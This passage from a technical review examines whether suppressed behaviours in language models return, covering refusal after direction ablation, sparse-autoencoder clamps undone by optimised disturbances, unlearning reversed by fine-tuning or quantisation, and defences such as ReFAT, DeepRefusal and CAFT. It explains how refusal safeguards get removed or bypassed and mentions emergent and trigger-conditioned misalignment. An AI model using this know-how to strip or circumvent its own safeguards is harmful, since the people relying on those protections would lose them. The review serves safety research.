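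These rates are too close to the maximum to compare the methods, and the few remaining "refusals" under the first two were answers that happened to contain words such as "cannot". However, a score based on the model's next-token probabilities, in which lower values are further from refusal, fell to −3.67 with layer 12's direction but only to about −1 with the other two methods.

No single layer's ablation is necessary, but this is weak evidence that the model stores refusal redundantly. Without ablation at layer 12, what that layer writes stays in the residual stream, and the ablation at layer 13 can remove it if the two layers' directions are similar. The ablation itself is redundant because it removes the same signal repeatedly. Showing that refusal is redundant would require ablating at one layer and finding that later layers write the signal again.

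### A causal handle or a complete bottleneck

Self-repair happens without help from the researcher. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) asked instead whether a suppressed behaviour can be deliberately brought back while the intervention stays active.

A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck only if no other permitted change to the activation can restore the behaviour while those features are held at their new values. An ordinary ablation experiment can show that a set of features is a causal handle, but not that it is a complete bottleneck.

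To test for a bottleneck, Cui and colleagues first clamped selected sparse-autoencoder features, holding them at fixed values. They then searched for a small disturbance to the activation that would restore the original behaviour. Because the search could trivially succeed by pushing the clamped features back to where they had been, they restricted it to disturbances that should leave those features in place, and afterwards checked how far the features had moved. They counted only cases in which the clamp had changed the behaviour.

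| Test | What the clamp suppressed | Recovered with clamped features held in place |
|---|---|---:|
| Concept probes | A probe's detection of a concept in a text | 74.9% |
| Unlearning | Correct answers to hazardous-biology questions | 90 of 91 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 Small's choice of the right name | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal, AdvBench prompts | Answers to harmful requests | 23 of 24 |
| Refusal, HarmBench prompts | Answers to harmful requests | 43 of 43 |

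Holding the features in place made recovery only slightly harder. Without that restriction, the search recovered 81.9% of the probed concepts and all 91 of the biology answers. Those 91 may cover far fewer distinct questions, because Cui and colleagues tested each question with its options in all 24 orders and counted each order separately. In the unlearning test, the restriction reduced the measured movement of the clamped features to zero.

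In their refusal test, Cui and colleagues strengthened refusal instead of ablating it. They clamped refusal features at a high value, which made Gemma-2B refuse harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. The model then recovered its willingness to answer, so the test is about whether someone could undo an added safeguard. It does not show that refusal returns after ablation.

The figure of 23 out of 24 also overstates recovery, because it counts any response that did not open with a refusal or a safety warning. Only 15 resembled the model's original answer, or 12 by a stricter standard. On the HarmBench prompts, 19 of 43 resembled the original. Clamping more features did not prevent recovery. With 5 to 20 features clamped, 93 to 100% of responses avoided a refusal opening. With 61 clamped, all did, but only 12.5% resembled the original answer, probably because clamping that many features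 itself damages the model's output.

Cui and colleagues then split each disturbance into parts and applied each part separately. The part the autoencoder leaves unexplained restored non-refusal on 23 of the 24 AdvBench prompts. Changes to unclamped features restored it on 2, and changes to the clamped features on none. They conclude that the unexplained part still contains enough information to produce the behaviour.

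This conclusion goes too far. At each layer, the clamp changes only the selected features and leaves the unexplained part alone, yet the model still refused. What the unexplained part already contained was therefore not enough to produce an answer, and the search had to add something to it.

The addition was to be expected in the part of the activation that the autoencoder leaves unexplained, because the search had to avoid the clamped features and many autoencoders register a feature only when its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a disturbance raises the reading from 0 to 0.5, the feature stays at zero and the change counts as unexplained. The result still matters for safety, because a monitor that used only the autoencoder's features would miss most of the effect of these disturbances.

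### Whether the model uses the route

Some route around a clamp almost always exists. Suppose that the score for a behaviour is

s = 0.9h₁ + 0.1h₂

and that a clamp lowers h₁ by 1. The score falls by 0.9, and raising h₂ by 9 restores it. If h₂ never varies by more than 1 in ordinary runs, the model could not take this route by itself. A strict bottleneck would require the score to depend on nothing except the clamped features, which is very unlikely when a researcher clamps 20 features in a space of thousands of dimensions.

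Recovery therefore depends heavily on the size of the disturbance. In a small test with six biology answers, Cui and colleagues recovered none under a tight size limit, four under a looser one and all six when they doubled the looser limit. On the HarmBench prompts, the disturbances averaged about 5% of the activation's length. That is small, but Cui and colleagues do not report how much activations normally vary in the same direction, which would be the more useful comparison.

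The search may also install a behaviour instead of uncovering one. In the unlearning test, the researchers gave the search the correct answer to each question as its target. With a wrong answer as the target, the search might have produced that just as easily. Recovering 90 answers out of 91 is therefore poor evidence that the clamped model still had the knowledge in usable form.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that several common interventions produce activations unlike those the model computes by itself. Some of these differences are harmless, but others can activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

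Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then optimised interventions to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways involved neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through these pathways. The search still succeeded when it was barred from the directions that really carried gender, and most of its successes then came from planted pathways. This restriction is worryingly similar to barring a search from the clamped features.

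Restricting later neurons to their normal range often exposed false successes, because they then disappeared. This test was unreliable when the planted pathways kept every neuron within that range. Measuring how far the edited activation was from natural ones did not identify the false successes.

Real models may have few such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range, but in one restricted test on Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%. The risk seems to vary considerably between models, and nobody has measured it for Cui and colleagues' disturbances.

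The goal of the search can also inflate its results, so a strong result from an optimised intervention may be due more to that goal than to the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied experiments that copy part of an activation from one input to another. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. If the whole moves a score by 1, one part can move it by 3 only if the rest moves it by about −2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an optimised direction had about three times the effect of the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the goal from the largest possible effect to the effect the network itself produces.

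Several controls would help to separate a route the model uses from one that the search creates:

- Random disturbances of the same size, under the same restriction, would show whether the clamped state is so fragile that almost any disturbance ends it.
- A search for wrong answers, or a search in a model that never had the behaviour, would measure how easily the method installs something new.
- A single disturbance found on some prompts and tested on others could not contain a separate answer for each prompt.
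- Restricting later neurons to their normal range, as Liu and Chen did, would catch some of the routes that ordinary inputs never use.
- Leaving out the search and sampling many responses would show how often the behaviour returns unprompted.

Cui and colleagues report none of these. Their comparisons with an unrestricted search, and with different numbers of clamped features, make it unlikely that the search simply reversed the clamp, but don't rule out installation. They claim only that recovery routes exist in the settings they tested, and describe the method as a diagnostic that needs full access to the model.

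### Recovery without a search

Changing the prompt gives better evidence about natural routes to refusal than adding an optimised disturbance, because the model computes the resulting activations itself. In the original refusal experiments, Llama-2 70B complied with few harmful requests under its default system prompt, even after weight ablation of its refusal direction. No optimised disturbance was involved, so although the direction could influence refusal in this model, refusal did not depend entirely on it.

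A model can also recover partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability reasonably well, although the steering was still active.

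The 70-billion-parameter model recovered like this in 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained such a restart. Instructing the large model to get back on track after wandering off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

Recovery depends partly on the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, so off-topic text can trigger a restart without steering. After a restart, having on-topic text to continue from explained only about half of the improvement. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while ablating random features did not reduce them.

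These experiments steered models off topic and did not ablate refusal, so the rates may not carry over. But an ablated model could also recover by using its own earlier output. Ablation at every layer and token removes a component from the activations and does not change the words already written. A model that has begun a harmful answer processes those words again at each step, and they could trigger a refusal through some other direction late in a long response. A test that examined only the opening would already have counted the request as answered.

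## Recovery after further training

Further training can change every weight in a model, including those edited to remove a behaviour. The behaviour could therefore return, even if nothing in the edited model could compensate for the ablation before that training. This matters most for open-weight models, because users often fine-tune them on their own data.

### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

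Glass and colleagues tested this on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, first ablating refusal in the weights. In the three Llama models, they removed the refusal direction completely from the matrices that write to the residual stream. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they only weakened it, by amounts that varied from layer to layer.

They then trained each edited model in two separate ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and answers, and estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a second model's scores. The prompts came from a different dataset, and a similar share of them worked against the edit. The scoring model gave harmful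 answers low scores.

The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
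| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

To express how much of an edit's effect survives, they use a preservation score. If R is the refusal rate, then

preservation = (R before the edit − R after training) / (R before the edit − R after the edit)

A score of 1 means that the edit kept its full effect, and 0 means that refusal returned to its original rate. For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the score is

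(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47

The average was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF.

This does not show that RLHF is the gentler method, because the two kinds of training used different data, and RLHF had a tenth of the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and fewer than half as many steps. RLHF also gave the models little chance to relearn refusal. It used about 107,500 prompts. If 0.1% of them called for a refusal and the model refused 6% of those, it would have produced only six or seven refusals for the scoring model to reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplied about 260 regardless of how the model responded.

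Glass and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the unedited models, and average refusal rose only from 0.90 to 0.94. They conclude that the training reversed the ablation in the edited models, because it did not make every model refuse more. But four of the five unedited models already had refusal rates of at least 0.96, which left little room for an increase. The fifth, SOLAR, rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning from the refusals in the training data, and repeating the training without those refusals would help to show how much.

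SOLAR's preservation score of −0.04 is also a little misleading. It suggests that none of the edit's effect remained, but after the same training, the edited model refused 62% of the prompts and the unedited model refused 79%.

Glass and colleagues also strengthened a direction for brevity in the same models, so that the models gave shorter answers. On average, 73% of this effect survived supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, which contains little that opposes short answers. They conclude that an edit loses more of its effect when the training data work against it. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the result for SOLAR, which lost the brevity edit completely. The researchers did not test the conclusion directly by varying the share of refusals in the data.

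The results for individual models are uncertain too. Only one condition was repeated, RLHF on the ablated Qwen3-14B, where refusal ranged from 13 to 16% over five runs. Results from supervised fine-tuning may vary more. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically differed in compliance by 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26.

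That work also found the opposite change in unedited chat models. Training on Alpaca, another general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 runs that used LoRA (a method that trains a small number of added weights), with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. So fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on the data and probably also on how much the model refuses to begin with.

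### Whether training undid the edit

The simplest explanation for the recovery would be that training put the deleted component back. Let E be the change that the edit made to the weights, and U the change that training made afterwards. Treating both as long lists of numbers, we can measure how much of the edit training reversed:

reversal = −(U·E) / (E·E)

This measure is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit and 0 if the two changes are at right angles. Across 20 runs, covering both edits and both kinds of training, Glass and colleagues found a maximum of 0.79% and an average of 0.09%. The maximum came from SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, where refusal had returned to its original rate even though more than 99% of the edit remained in place.

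On average, further training changed how the layers write along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as it changed how they write along random directions. But in the six runs on fully ablated Llama models, the new pattern of writing had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original. The strength of the edited matrices' writing along the direction recovered by less than 2% in every run.

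These measurements rule out a return to the old weights. They leave open whether refusal still travels along the old direction, because a small change to the weights can restore much of a signal. Suppose that a layer has an internal vector z = (0.05, 1) on harmful prompts, and writes along the refusal direction with weights p = (10, 0). It writes

p·z = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

Ablation changes p to (0, 0). If training then adds q = (0, 0.2), the layer writes 0.2 along the same direction, which is 40% of the original signal. But q is only 2% as long as the original p and is at right angles to it, so the reversal is zero.

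Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they did not ablate it again to check. They also did not trace how the models regained refusal. Refusal might now depend on other directions, or later layers might have become more sensitive to what remained of the old one. The second possibility is easiest to imagine in Qwen and SOLAR, where the edit had only weakened the refusal direction. Those two models recovered the most, although they also differ from the Llama models in other ways.

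*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse while its known refusal directions are ablated, so that it has to learn a new mechanism. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of an ablated model is somewhat similar and could have the same effect unintentionally. But training can also restore an old mechanism. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that ended with the wrong name, which disrupted the attention heads that normally copy the right one. The original mechanism returned after a few passes of training on correct sentences, possibly because they had damaged it by training rather than by deleting a direction.

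### Suppressing one of two entangled features

The possible routes are easier to study in a network small enough to understand completely. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) used an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Because 16 features share four dimensions, their directions overlap. In the main experiments, two features called A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions.

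The researchers trained the network to keep B's output close to zero while still reconstructing the other features. Ablation is a poor way to do this because removing B's direction also removes A's. It raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output layer suppressed B's output without affecting A.

To compute B's output, the network adds a constant, called the bias, to a score and replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose the score is 0.8 when only B is present and −0.8 when only A is present, and that training lowers the bias from −0.1 to −1.2. When only B is present, the total is now −0.4, so B's output is zero. Restoring the old bias raises that output to 0.7, and B's output is still zero when only A is present.

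In the trained networks, restoring the bias partially recovered detection of B, raising the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

A second intervention removed the minus sign from negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. In the example, this gives 0.4 for B but 2.0 for A. It also raised B's output in the real networks, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was usually higher when B was absent. Testing only inputs that contained B might have made this look like a recovery. The refusal experiments have a similar limitation, because Glass and colleagues measured refusal only on harmful prompts. The retrained models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

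Restoring the bias stopped working when Samanta and colleagues also let the compressing layers train. The length of B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. A linear probe of the hidden numbers reached only 0.511. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.722, so some information about B had survived, but adding a small amount of noise reduced that probe's AUROC to 0.502.

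Training only the 15 outputs other than B's caused nearly all of this shrinkage. B was unrelated to the other features, so its overlap with them only added errors to their reconstruction, and shrinking B reduced those errors. When the researchers kept B out of the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink.

Here, further training on other tasks made a suppressed feature harder to recover, whereas in the language models it brought refusal back. One reason may be that B was not useful for other tasks. Whether a request is harmful depends on its topic and wording, which a language model needs for many tasks, so ordinary training is less likely to remove that information. Consistent with this, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that linear probes could still detect harmfulness in models whose refusal had weakened. The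 language models' training data also contained refusals, which directly reinforced the suppressed behaviour.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave like their network. Even in their experiments, the AUROC after restoring the bias fell to 0.538 when they added one layer. The study is more useful for learning how to test for recovery than for predicting when it will occur.

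### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, usually through further training that penalises correct answers about that data. Researchers have studied recovery from unlearning much more than recovery from ablation, and the early results were discouraging. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts that could not be guessed from the first set. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, recovered nearly all of the original performance by training on unrelated data.

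Newer measurements vary more. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B forget a collection of research abstracts and computer code through 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then trained it briefly on three kinds of data. The table shows its accuracy on the forgotten material after this training, in percent.

| Amount of new training data, relative to the forgotten data | Trained on forgotten data | Trained on retained data | Trained on unrelated data |
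|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on all the forgotten data could teach it again, so recovery after such training is weak evidence of what the model had kept. Training on unrelated data avoids that problem, but this unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the data the model was meant to retain fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. The unrelated text may therefore have mainly restored the model's ability to predict any text.

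*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forgotten facts, after giving both the same further training. If both reach the same accuracy, the unlearned model has no hidden advantage. Training the second model is practical for the small models in that study, but would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

When further training restores knowledge that the new training data do not contain, that is better evidence of suppression. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that training on forgotten cybersecurity material also restored a model's performance in biology, and vice versa. The unlearning had probably suppressed both subjects in a similar way, and training on either one weakened that suppression, since a model is unlikely to learn biology from texts about computer security.

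*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery after training on harmless data to similar sentence structure rather than similar topics. If this also holds for refusal, a few hundred formulaic refusals could restore refusal on many subjects they never mention.

Another test copies activations from the original model into the unlearned one. This can restore forgotten answers, but the original model may be supplying the knowledge. *Representational Inertia* (2026) instead computed a direction from the unlearned model alone. That direction still recovered part of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

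Some unlearning is harder to reverse. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the data to be forgotten. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on an equal amount of unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The method also reduced accuracy on the retained data from 65.5% to 51.4%. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where accuracy on the forgotten material recovered by 7 and 5 points. However, the researchers did not train on the forgotten material in any of these runs, and doing so had been by far the fastest way to recover it in the earlier experiment.

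### Recovery through quantisation

Quantising a model can also restore forgotten answers, without any training. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, which can be stored in fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place on average, and that this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation to 8 bits had little effect.

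They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. The possible values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 1, both round to 0 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 3.13 and 1.56, so most of the change remains.

Some of the apparent recovery would also occur in a model with nothing to recover. After one unlearning method, 4-bit quantisation raised a model's score on questions about the Harry Potter novels from 15.1 to 34.6. A quantised model fine-tuned only on fan-written material about the novels scored 24.1, and the quantised original model scored 36.8. The unlearned model therefore still recovered most of the gap between 24.1 and 36.8.

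More recent studies find smaller effects. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that 4-bit quantisation of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on hazardous-biology questions by at most 5 to 7 percentage points (the abstract and introduction give slightly different figures). The changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller than a rounding step. The paper's method enlarges each change enough to survive rounding, and quantisation then lowered accuracy by a further 4 points.

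Other recent methods are also fairly resistant to quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised a model's score for knowledge of forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, but not its score for forgotten novels. The large recovery in the 2024 experiments therefore does not occur with every method and test.

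The rounding explanation is also incomplete. Suppose unlearning raises each of 1,000 weights by 1% of a rounding step, and the weights are spread evenly between the possible rounded values. About 990 will round to the same value as before, and about 10 will move up by a whole step. The total change is about 10 steps, the same as before rounding. Rounding makes the change noisier but does not cancel it on average.

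Weight ablation usually changes each weight only slightly, but the changes add up along one direction, so their combined effect may survive the rounding in quantisation better than a finely balanced unlearning update does. Glass and colleagues mention quantisation as a possible threat to edits like theirs but did not test it.

### What to expect for toxicity

No one seems to have published a test of whether ablated toxicity returns after further training, so any expectation has to be inferred from results on refusal and unlearning.

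The closest evidence concerns toxicity reduced by DPO. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes that reduction as fragile, citing GPT-2 experiments by Lee, Bai and colleagues. But those experiments restored toxicity by intervening inside the model, not by training it on new data.

Refusal returned to a large extent after further training on 262,144 examples, about 260 of which were refusals. A similarly small share of abusive text might therefore bring back toxic language, and a developer could easily overlook that much in data from forums or customer chats. Toxicity might return even more easily than refusal, because the scores after GLOSS suggest that ablation removes less of it. But refusals may be unusually easy to relearn from a few examples because they are short and similar, while toxic language is more varied. Training data without abusive text would probably do much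 less to undo the edit.

A developer who ablates toxicity should therefore measure the model's toxicity again after any further training, not just check that the edit is still in the weights.

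## Trials of safeguards that use or resist ablation

Ablation can remove a model's refusals, but developers can also use it to correct a model that refuses too much or to control what a model learns during fine-tuning. Other researchers train models to keep refusing after ablation. Both efforts depend on how behaviours are encoded, which is disputed. If wanted and unwanted behaviour share a direction, removing one damages the other. A model trained to keep refusing after losing one direction may still depend on another.

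### Removing false refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", because they resemble harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these false refusals and keep the justified ones. They computed two directions as differences in means, using 128 prompts per set. The true-refusal direction v is the difference between harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones. The false-refusal direction w is the difference between harmless prompts that sound harmful and the same ordinary ones.

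Ablating w by itself went badly. Llama 2 7B then answered every prompt in one set of harmless lookalikes, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two directions evidently overlap. The remedy was to subtract the overlap before ablating:

w′ = w − v(v·w)

Suppose harmful prompts are at (5, 0), lookalikes at (3, 4) and ordinary prompts at (0, 0), and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 4. Then v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Ablating w moves harmful prompts to (3.2, −2.4), where the coordinates add up to 0.8, so the model answers them. Removing w's overlap with v and rescaling gives w′ = (0, 1). Ablating w′ leaves harmful prompts at (5, 0), so the model still refuses them, and moves lookalikes to (3, 0), so it answers them.

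The table gives results, in percent, before and after ablation of w′. The harmful rates come from a safety classifier, which probably explains why they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9, 74.2 | 3.2, 2.3 | 52.9, 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3, 47.6 | 3.1, 6.1 | 66.9, 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8, 65.6 | 1.6, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.2 |
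| Llama 2 13B | 5.5, 26.7 | 1.6, 2.3 | 53.6, 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7, 30.5 | 2.3, 0.8 | 63.8, 63.4 |

The method seems to reduce safety only slightly, but 128 harmful prompts are too few to measure this well. For Llama 2 7B, the number of harmful prompts answered rose from two to seven. The benefit also depended on the test. The lookalikes in the table come from the same dataset as the prompts used to find w. On OKTest, a separate set of harmless questions, compliance changed by between −1 and +6 percentage points.

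A developer can also subtract only part of the overlap, which makes the model more permissive. With full subtraction, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 80% it answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 60% it answered without the warning. Compliance with harmful requests also rose as the subtraction weakened, but much more slowly in Llama 2 13B than in three of the other models, so no single setting suits every model.

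### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. The trainer picks a subspace that represents the unwanted concept and ablates it during training, but not when the finished model runs.

This works through the gradients that tell each layer how to change. Let h′ = (I − P)h be the ablated activation, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to h′. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is then

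(I − P)g

Suppose the first coordinate carries the unwanted concept, the second carries the task, and the gradient is g = (−3, −1). Without ablation, training would mainly raise the first coordinate. Ablation removes the first component of the gradient, so earlier layers receive (0, −1) and learn only to raise the second coordinate. This blocks only the chosen subspace, so if the model also represents the concept along another direction, training can still use that direction.

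According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The method was labour-intensive because each model needed its own sparse autoencoder and people to interpret the features.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later compared CAFT with several alternatives in nine setups, each with training data that showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one setup, the data gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, other methods offered a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, results varied greatly between setups, and the researchers were promoting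 a method of their own. Still, developers clearly should not expect a tenfold reduction everywhere just because two models showed one.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, adding an unwanted trait during training. They first compute a persona vector e by averaging the model's activations when a system prompt makes it act out a trait, such as evil, and subtracting the average when the prompt asks it to be helpful. They then add αe, a scaled copy of e, to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

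Steering a model toward a trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose that imitating the harmful examples requires a component of 5 along e. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply all 5. If steering already supplies 5, the weights don't need to change in that direction, which is how the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. If steering supplies 8, training pushes the weights to contribute −3, and the finished model is shifted away from the trait. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect in this second way.

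They also tested it independently by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with persona vector | Questions like the training data, ordinary training | Questions like the training data, with persona vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
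| Code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

Emergent misalignment fell by 96.6% on average, and the answers became more coherent. In three of the four cases, the model also learned less of the narrow behaviour in its training data. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because a company that sells fine-tuning wants customers to be able to teach narrow behaviours, but it would help a developer who had accidentally included bad medical advice in the data.

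The method did not hinder supervised learning of two harmless tasks, a modified form of algebra and question answering in Faroese, but it did hinder reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the persona vector at low strength, accuracy ended at 66.0%, and at the strength used in the other tests, it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, and steering made those answers worse.

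A model that scores low for a trait on standard questions may still show it under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model misaligned when its context contains certain triggers, although it doesn't study persona vectors. Riché and colleagues found such triggers after inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave during training and drops it afterwards. A system prompt telling the model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant brought the misalignment back.

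### Training refusal to survive ablation

*Refusal feature adversarial training* (ReFAT) ablates the refusal direction during training while still rewarding refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse without that direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while ablating the difference-in-means direction on some of them. They recomputed this direction every four steps because it moves as the weights change. Ordinary conversations in the training data protected the models' other abilities.

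*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which ablates a single direction at random layers and tokens during training. It computes the direction before training and keeps it fixed. It selects each layer with probability 0.5, and each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, so it ablates about a quarter of the positions. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun.

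Extended refusal changes the wording of refusals without intervening on the activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical explanation. They hypothesise that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, while longer ones spread it out.

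The table gives the original results. The rates for extended refusal are 100 minus its reported refusal score.

| Method | Model | Harmful requests answered after ablation, original model (%) | The same, with the training (%) | MMLU before ablation, original and trained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 10.4 | 65.9, 65.2 |
| ReFAT | Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 21.1 | 58.9, 58.2 |
| ReFAT | Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 18.8 | 52.0, 52.4 |
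| DeepRefusal | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 0.2 | 63.8, 63.6 |
| DeepRefusal | Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 36.9 | 46.4, 46.8 |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 0.0 | 50.2, 50.9 |
| Extended refusal | Llama 2 7B | 79.3 | 7.3 | 47.5, 46.4 |
| Extended refusal | Qwen2.5 3B | 84.9 | 9.1 | 65.6, 65.0 |
| Extended refusal | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.4 | 3.3 | 60.9, 59.6 |

The methods can't be ranked from these figures. The unprotected Llama 3 8B answered 53.3% of requests in one study and 92.5% in another, so the ablations, prompts or judges must have differed a great deal.

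DeepRefusal's Llama 2 result is the most informative about directions. The trained model answered no harmful requests when Xie and colleagues ablated the direction computed from the original model, but it answered 36.9% of them when they ablated a new direction computed from the trained model. Training had made the old direction unnecessary for refusal, but a good part of the model's refusal now depended on a single new direction.

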